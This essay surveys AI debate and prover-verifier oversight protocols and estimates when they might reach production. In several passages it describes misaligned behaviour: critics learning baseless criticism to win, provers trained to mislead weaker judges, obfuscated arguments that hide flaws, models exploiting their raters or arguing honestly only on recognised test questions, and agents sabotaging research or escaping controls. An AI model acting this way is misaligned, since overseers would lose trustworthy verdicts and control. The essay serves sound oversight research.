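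They also cite a concurrent experiment on easier mathematics problems. The proposer's accuracy rose there too, but the critic learned to win with harsh, baseless criticism, and the judge became less reliable as training continued. Debate training can therefore improve answers while making the debates worse. A developer who wants good answers might accept that, unless they also want to rely on the judge's verdicts.

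### How much the opponent has to learn

Training both debaters is expensive, so Arcadia Alignment (2026), a research group, looked for a cheaper way to predict the effects of training. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique, which cost about $500 per problem. Choosing the solution that a weak judge rated highest out of ten or twenty imitates the pressure of training without changing the model.

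On programming problems, choosing the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy, and adding a critic reversed this. Choosing the strongest critiques as well made no significant difference, which suggests an untrained critic may be enough. But the main results came from only 28 questions, and the method could have missed a small effect.

Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a critic that did not learn alongside Alice was no better than having no critic, or worse. The two results may be compatible. In real training, Alice can discover a trick on one question and use it on thousands of others, so she can learn to exploit a critic that doesn't change. Arcadia Alignment treats each question separately and acknowledges that its method cannot detect such habits.

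### Provers and verifiers that learn

Other researchers have stayed closer to interactive proofs, with a single prover and no opposing debater. In 2021 Cem Anil and colleagues introduced prover-verifier games, in which both sides are neural networks. The verifier earns rewards for correct verdicts, and the prover's objective partly conflicts with that. In 2024 Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues trained language models this way, mainly to make solutions easier for people to follow. The helpful prover became more accurate, and the verifier became harder to fool.

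In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) compared several such games. The first task was to decide whether two small networks, each with about ten points, were the same apart from the names of the points. They limited the verifier so that it could not solve the task alone, but it could learn to pick a point in one network and request the matching point in the other from the prover. With this kind of exchange, the verifier learned to recognise matching networks almost perfectly. It did not improve when the prover could send only one message, because it could not then make a request.

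In their second task, which was closer to real work, GPT-4o was the prover and the weaker GPT-4o-mini was the verifier, which had to decide whether a Python program met its description. Half of the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the best protocols improved the verifier's accuracy by about 11% over a verifier that trained alone.

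Part of that advantage came from a weak baseline, because the verifier trained alone had learned to reject most programs. When Hammond and Adam-Day changed the training method to prevent this, its average accuracy rose substantially, while the effect on the interactive protocols was small and uneven. The new method did reduce the number of programs that each verifier got wrong in all ten attempts, which is a measure closer to soundness than average accuracy.

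Hammond and Adam-Day proved that one of their games has a valid proof system as its solution, but only if the verifier minimises its error on the worst possible input. Ordinary training instead minimises the average error on a sample. A verifier that is right about 99% of programs could still be wrong about one particular program every time, and a dishonest prover will submit that program if it can choose what to submit.

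The theorem also assumes that training finds the solution of the game, which nobody can promise for a large neural network. Hammond and Adam-Day therefore write that these methods are weaker than their counterparts in cryptography and should not be seen as a guarantee of safety. They also warn that such games train a powerful model to mislead a weaker one, and that the powerful model might then mislead people.

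A proof system can remain sound if only the prover is trained. In 2024, Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and two colleagues proposed self-proving models, which are trained to produce proofs that a fixed verifier accepts. The verifier is an ordinary algorithm that has already been proved sound. For example, a model might output 6 as the greatest common divisor of 30 and 42, along with the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 2 × 42. The verifier checks the arithmetic and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both 30 and 42 must also divide the right-hand side, which equals 6, so no common divisor can be larger than 6.

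This verifier rejects false answers however badly the model behaves. Training affects only completeness, because the model may reach the right answer and still fail to produce a valid proof. But somebody has to design a sound verifier for each kind of question, and as with SNARKs, that rules out questions of human judgement.

| What learns | What remains of soundness | What remains of completeness |
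|---|---|---|
| Only the prover | The original guarantee | A measured success rate |
| Prover and verifier | A measured error rate against the provers tested | A measured success rate |
| Two debaters before a fixed AI judge | A measured error rate for that judge and those debaters | A measured success rate |

### Whether anyone has tested obfuscated arguments

Researchers discovered the obfuscated arguments problem in experiments with human debaters and human judges, reported in *Debate update* (Barnes, 2020). They repeatedly found and fixed flaws in the rules, but found no fix for arguments whose fatal error was too hard to locate. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests that, because the problem emerged without prompting, debaters may tend towards such arguments in some settings.

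Later trials have done little to show how common the problem is. Irving and his colleagues released prover-estimator debate in June 2025. In an online discussion of it, he wrote that the experiments since the original paper, on debate and other methods, had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He also praised Barnes's experiments for setting a high standard of success. A trial that tests only whether debate beats consultancy by a few points can succeed even if a skilled liar would win every difficult case.

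The 2026 trials have not filled this gap. Each side in Carro and colleagues' debates had three turns of 100 words, which leaves little room to hide a flaw among many steps. Kenton and colleagues measured whether the judge accepted wrong answers, but did not record whether the critic knew an error existed but failed to find it.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) came closest, because it trained models to use the prover-estimator protocol itself. The models were small, with one to eight billion parameters, and they debated long texts. A stronger model stood in for the human judge and checked the final subclaims.

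Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover hardly changed during training. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to one half.

Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and what models can learn through ordinary training, and say that small models were not the only cause. Their evidence for this is weak. Training the largest model for 120 rounds took four days, and they list small models and short debates among the likely reasons for the failure. They also did not measure obfuscation. Since the models failed to learn even when nobody was trying to hide a flaw, the experiment provides little evidence about whether the protocol would stop someone from hiding one.

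A direct test would need arguments with planted errors that neither debater could easily find. The researchers would have to know where the errors were, and the debaters would have to be skilled enough to exploit them. Guan and Hou suggest running such a test only after models can learn the basic game.

### What companies train with

Developers need no judge for work that software can check. Li and colleagues explain that much recent progress has come from rewarding models for correct numerical answers, valid machine-checked proofs and programs that pass their tests. Elasky and colleagues report that companies still rely heavily on ratings by human experts and other language models when no such check exists, citing published accounts by developers, including the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

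Both kinds of rating come from methods that had no soundness proof. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, showed people pairs of short clips and asked which behaviour they preferred. The researchers trained one model to predict these preferences, then used its predictions to train another model to satisfy them. In December 2022 Anthropic replaced many of the human ratings with a list of written principles. The model criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, and an AI system then judged which answers followed them better.

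The table compares the papers with early products that used each method.

| Method | Paper | Product | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | OpenAI's InstructGPT models, January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| Learning from human preferences | June 2017 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 years 5 months |
| Training on written principles | December 2022 | Anthropic's Claude, March 2023 | 3 months |

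Debate has taken longer. Irving and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and more than eight years later Kenton and colleagues still described their results as an early step. Their paper reports an experiment, and its wording suggests that Google DeepMind did not yet rely on debate to train its released models. Companies disclose only part of how they train their models, so some may use debate without saying so.

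Related ideas have come closer to production. Li and colleagues describe as "debate-like" a large 2025 training project for mathematics by Zhihong Shao and colleagues, in which one model criticised a proof and another criticised the criticism. The project shares the idea that a critic can help a judge, but the guarantees of the debate theorems do not apply to it. OpenAI said in June 2024 that it was beginning to give its human raters an AI critic that points out mistakes in code. Such critics help people find errors, although Elasky and colleagues note that they also report errors that do not exist.

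### What the shorter delay measures

The three months between Anthropic's paper and Claude's release are a poor measure of how long the idea took to develop. Anthropic had been building Claude before it published the paper, so the gap partly reflects when it chose to publish. Training with written principles also reused most of the methods for learning from human preferences, which other developers had already tested in products.

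The longer delay for learning from human preferences is more informative, but some of it passed before the method had a practical use. The 2017 experiments trained simulated robots and programs that played Atari games, and language models that the public would want to talk to came later. Companies then had a strong commercial reason to adopt the method, because it made the models noticeably better at following instructions. They would have less commercial reason to adopt a method that mainly prevents mistakes nobody notices.

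Developers could release these products without knowing the method was sound, because their tests had to show only that people preferred the results. By 2026, researchers were still trying to stop models from exploiting the human or AI judges that rated them.

Debate could reach products in the same way. Kenton and colleagues' version can be useful without a theorem, and a company might adopt it because accuracy holds up better during training. The company would then be using a method called debate without proof that a false answer loses, which theorists have been trying to provide.

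## What the lags imply for when oversight protocols could matter

No published study appears to use the history of proof systems or model checking to estimate when AI oversight protocols will be ready. The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on how events in the history of debate are matched to events in the histories of the older techniques. The table gives the same five dates for each technique, as far as anyone can establish them.

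| Technique | First theorem | Affordable design | Prototype | Production use | Routine use | Years from first theorem to production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose proof systems | 1985 or 1992 | 2007–2008 | 2013 | 2016 | No agreed year | 31 or 24 |
| Zero-knowledge identification | 1985 | 1986 | – | 1989 at the earliest | – | 4 or more |
| Model checking of chips | 1981 | 1981 | 1981–1983 | 1996–2000 | 2001, for Intel's arithmetic circuits | 15 to 19 |
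| Model checking of software | 1981 | 1981 | 1981–1983 | 2006 | Not yet, for most programmers | 25 |
| Learning from human preferences | None | 2017 | 2017 | 2022 | By 2026, among AI developers | About 5, from the first paper |
| Debate | 2018 | 2023 | 2024–2026 | None known | None | At least 8 so far |

Debate's prototypes are experiments that trained models to argue before a judge, without the guarantee that the theorems offer.

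### From past lags to future dates

Interactive proofs took 31 years to get from their founding paper to Zcash. If debate, proposed in 2018, took as long, its first production use would come in 2049. Counting from the PCP theorem instead shortens the lag to 24 years and gives 2042. But both lags include the years before 2008, when honest provers had no feasible general protocol, and debate has already passed that stage for some arguments. Doubly-efficient debate, from 2023, is closer to the protocol that Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum published in 2008. Zcash launched eight years after that protocol, and the same lag would put the first production use of debate in 2031.

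| Lag taken from | Years | Starting point for debate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proofs to Zcash | 31 | First theorem, 2018 | 2049 |
| PCP theorem to Zcash | 24 | First theorem, 2018 | 2042 |
| Model checking to chip design | 15 to 19 | First theorem, 2018 | 2033–2037 |
| Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol to Zcash | 8 | Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | 2031 |
| The same | 8 | Li and colleagues' debate for stable arguments, 2026 | 2034 |
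| Pinocchio to Zcash | 3 | Google DeepMind's training experiment, 2026 | 2029 |

2031 seems the most reasonable of these estimates, because debate has a design that is practical to run but no prototype with the theorem's guarantee. But the 2023 design is practical only if an AI system can write out its whole argument. For many of the tasks people most want to supervise, 2034 may be the better estimate, and even that assumes the arguments are stable.

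Other start dates are just as easy to defend but give useless answers. For example, the mathematics behind debate goes back to 1981, and adding 31 years gives 2012, six years before anyone proposed using debate on AI.

The estimate also depends on the choice of end date. Zcash was in production from 2016, but its proofs were not sound until October 2018, ten years after the 2008 protocol. Waiting for a sound system would move the estimate from 2031 to 2033. Zcash's first pool with a machine-checked circuit opened in July 2026, and that 18-year lag would give 2041. A currency can survive if nobody exploits its flaws before they are fixed, but overseers of a very capable AI system might not be able to count on that, so the later dates may be more relevant to them.

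These years can't give a probability, because they come from only two fields. If the lags of three techniques were independent draws from the same distribution, the third would have only a one in three chance of falling between the other two, since it would be equally likely to be the shortest, the middle or the longest. The actual evidence is weaker than that, because anyone who picks these two fields already knows that both succeeded, and debate may never reach production.

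### Forecasts of AI progress

Oversight protocols matter most once AI systems do important work that people can't check. Forecasters disagree by more than 20 years about when AI will reach the relevant levels of ability.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, sharply shortened its forecast in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. The term means, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

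Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR thought Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%.

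Lifland and colleagues used several methods to project this forward, and typically got dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of them rely on METR's estimate or on AI companies' reports about their own work. Lifland and colleagues also published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought errors were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

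A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed in April and May 2026 gave much later dates. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines the milestone as a commercial AI system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting contests, gave a median of 2047.

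Multiplying the experts' two median answers gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050, so the headline year makes them sound more confident than they were. But the panel's short-term forecasts were too slow. The median forecast was that by the end of 2026 AI could complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR reported that one model had reached 3.1 hours. The panel also answered six months before METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration.

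If the AI Futures Project is right, debate arriving in 2031 would be about four years too late. If the panel's median is right, debate could arrive as late as 2049 and still be just early enough. But oversight could become necessary before either milestone, because an AI system doesn't have to outperform professionals in every occupation to produce research its overseers can't evaluate.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2018 debate paper, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and is calling for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Lifland and colleagues also want a pause, or at least a slower pace. Either would give oversight researchers more time, provided they could keep working in the meantime.

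### Why debate could arrive sooner

Much of the time between 2008 and 2016 went into reducing the prover's work, and debate needs less of that reduction. If a model writes an answer and two debaters each write three replies of the same length, the models write seven texts instead of one, and the judge has to read them. Doing this for every answer would be expensive for a company, but the overhead is far below the 100,000-fold overhead of proving an ordinary program. In Google DeepMind's training experiment, the critic wrote at most 150 words about each solution. The main expense is likely to be human judgement, which the protocols are designed to save.

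Adoption could also be quick, because only a few companies train the most capable models. Each can change its training methods without waiting for a common standard like the one encrypted email needed. But the companies may still adopt debate slowly if customers don't notice the errors it prevents.

AI now does much of the engineering that used to take people years. The clearest example is the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a 129-page proof in 1995. About ten years later, the Dutch computer scientist Jan Bergstra proposed writing it in a form that a computer could check. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard at Imperial College London started a multi-year community effort to do this. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude finished the work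 in 11 days, writing 13 million lines in the proof language Lean and proving 29,500 intermediate theorems.

Martin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that early attempts at the proof failed because the agents lost track of what the others had done. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded which statements still needed proofs, with a researcher directing the work. In a second run, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without the platform or a researcher's direction. The new proof was one-seventh as long as the original. But these agents started with 59 intermediate milestones and 47 lemmas from the earlier proof, so their time can't be compared with the 11 days the original took.

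Wiles had found the proof before either run, so the work was more like turning a published protocol into verified software than inventing one. Such work could still help debate. The first version of prover-estimator debate contained a faulty theorem for about a year before other researchers repaired it, and trying to write the proof in Lean would probably have exposed the flaw much sooner.

A rough calculation shows how much time AI could save by speeding up engineering. If the three years between Pinocchio and Zcash were all engineering, and AI could have done that work ten times faster, the eight-year lag would fall to 5.3 years and the 2031 date would move to 2028. Saving more time would also require faster progress on the theory. AI systems have begun to produce important results in theoretical computer science, so this is possible.

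Some developers may also avoid the need for debate by choosing tasks that a machine can check. In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, von Hippel, who co-founded a company that automates formalisation, proposes that an AI system asked to write a program should also have to prove that the program has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviour. A theorem prover would then check the proof. Von Hippel acknowledges that this approach can't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon, because no theorem describes that kind of harm. The approach also costs more than having no safety check, so AI companies and their customers would need persuading.

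### AI agents as alignment researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested whether AI agents can improve alignment methods. They chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, leaking private information, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing training methods, trying them on a model with two to seven billion parameters, and using the scores to plan their next attempts.

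The experiment made cheating difficult. The agents never saw the test questions, and a separate monitor read their code before it ran. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. On all ten failures, the top method did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents did not know about. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

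Twenty-eight experienced researchers proposed ideas for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing the results. The agents' score was also the best of about 150, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be partly luck. Starting the agents from a human idea did not change how well they did.

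For debate, the more important fact is that every failure already had a benchmark. An agent can try 150 ways to reduce sycophancy because the benchmark shows after each attempt whether sycophancy went down. The researchers contrast this with scalable oversight, where success is hard to measure.

In an earlier Anthropic experiment that dealt with oversight more directly, nine agents looked for ways to train a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. A score of 1 meant that the strong model did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers. After 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, the agents reached 0.97 on a set of chat data. They could improve steadily because the experiment scored them against correct answers, which an overseer lacks on the tasks that need oversight.

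### Why debate could take longer

Someone also has to decide which protocols are worth developing, and AI models have not been good at this kind of judgement. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers rated proposals for AI safety research, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their ratings. On the resulting test of 92 pairs of proposals, the best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers.

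With so few pairs, each model's margin of error is about ten percentage points, so 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. The pairs should also have been fairly easy, since Baig and colleagues kept only those with a clear difference in ratings from researchers who felt confident. Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, scoring 69%. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

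Models do much better when somebody else chooses the problem. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design a series of experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same score as the best human expert with less than half as much computing, at about a thirtieth of the average cost. The margin of error on the computing advantage was wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

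*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) asked models to write proposals based on the literature up to 2025, then compared more than 90,000 of them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of human research but were far behind on concrete approaches. A proposal could be good even if nobody published anything like it within a year. Together, the three tests suggest that AI can already speed up experiments on debate, but that people still need to choose the experiments and decide what the results mean.

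The lack of a specification is probably a more lasting obstacle. Human judgement of a contract or a research plan resembles the control logic of Intel's chips more than their arithmetic in this respect. Outside arithmetic, Intel still relied mainly on simulation in 2016, 35 years after the first papers on model checking. Adding 35 years to 2018 gives 2053, later than any of the dates in the projection.

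Developers may also fail to notice when an oversight protocol isn't working. Like a counterfeit Zcash coin, a false answer that persuades the judge looks genuine. The developer would see a high rate of accepted answers and might conclude that the protocol was ready. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes a similar danger in letting AI agents take over alignment research. Even agents that aren't sabotaging the work could produce a convincing but badly mistaken argument that a dangerous system is safe. Faster research would then lead to earlier deployment without producing a sound protocol any sooner.

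### What theory can do before deployment

A theorem about oversight can influence decisions well before a company puts a protocol into production, for instance by showing developers that a design cannot work. The projections leave out this earlier influence because they assume a protocol is useless until it is in production, which is roughly true of a payment system.

The 2025 impossibility result for single-prover protocols means no company needs to spend years looking for a way to check every kind of human judgement with one prover and a few questions. Theory can also expose subtler mistakes, such as one Chen and colleagues describe in a first attempt at a single-prover protocol for computations whose later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose a program first asks which clauses of a contract concern payment, then asks whether those clauses are fair. A verifier who spot-checks the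 first list can only establish that it is close to correct. Several slightly different lists would pass, each leading to a different second list, so the prover could still choose among them during the checking.

The researchers fix this by making the prover send a checksum, a short summary that depends on every entry, for both lists at the start. The prover then has to stick to one version. In a deployed system, this mistake might have gone unnoticed for years, like the one in Zcash's setup, but here the researchers lost only some time.

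Theory can also help developers organise a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 Marie Buhl and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute sketched one based on debate, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. Their argument needs four claims to be true:

1. Training has made the agent good at debate.
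2. An agent that is good at debate gives mostly honest answers.
3. The agent stays honest after the company starts using it.
4. The company can tolerate the errors that remain.

The evidence for these claims is incomplete. Experiments can test the first, and so far training has often produced critics that quibble instead of pointing out real errors. The theorems bear on the second, for arguments that meet their conditions. They provide little support for the third, because a model can change with further training or meet unfamiliar tasks. Whether the fourth holds depends on the job. If an agent gives 10,000 answers and one in a thousand is wrong, the company gets about ten wrong answers. That may be acceptable in routine experiments, where others will repeat the work, but not if a single answer could let the agent escape its controls.

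Experimenters can also use the theorems' assumptions to decide what to measure. Several of the newer protocols require that a few wrong human answers don't change the conclusion. Researchers could take a real task with 10,000 recorded judgements, alter 100 of them, and see whether the conclusion changes. If it does, the task isn't robust at that level. Otherwise, they would still have to search for more damaging combinations, because a dishonest prover would not choose its errors at random. This test doesn't need a debate-trained model, so researchers could start before any protocol is ready.

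### When practice comes first

People have often managed without theory. They gambled for thousands of years before mathematicians developed a theory of probability, and they ran central banks long before modern macroeconomics. Engineers also built AT&T's bug-finding program of 1980 and trained AI on human preferences without waiting for a theory.

Attention to theory doesn't guarantee success in the market either. Cardano's developers designed the blockchain around academic research and formal methods. It has not displaced Ethereum, even though attackers have stolen hundreds of millions of dollars from Ethereum programs. This is weak evidence about the value of theory, because Ethereum started earlier and already had more users. But it does show that customers may accept serious security failures for other advantages.

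People who favour practice also point out that theorems rest on simplified assumptions. A proof about training might assume that a model changes in infinitely small steps, while real training takes larger steps and could produce a different model. They think developers should build systems, observe and fix their failures, and use theory mainly to explain what they find.

Theory sometimes comes before practice. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one, and nobody could have found SNARKs by trial and error. Whether practice can improve without theory depends largely on whether failures are visible. A gambler who misjudges the odds loses money and can learn from it, but a judge who accepts a false answer may never find out, so experience alone won't improve the protocol. Developers can get some feedback by testing debate on questions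 with known answers, but a model that recognises those questions might argue honestly only on them.
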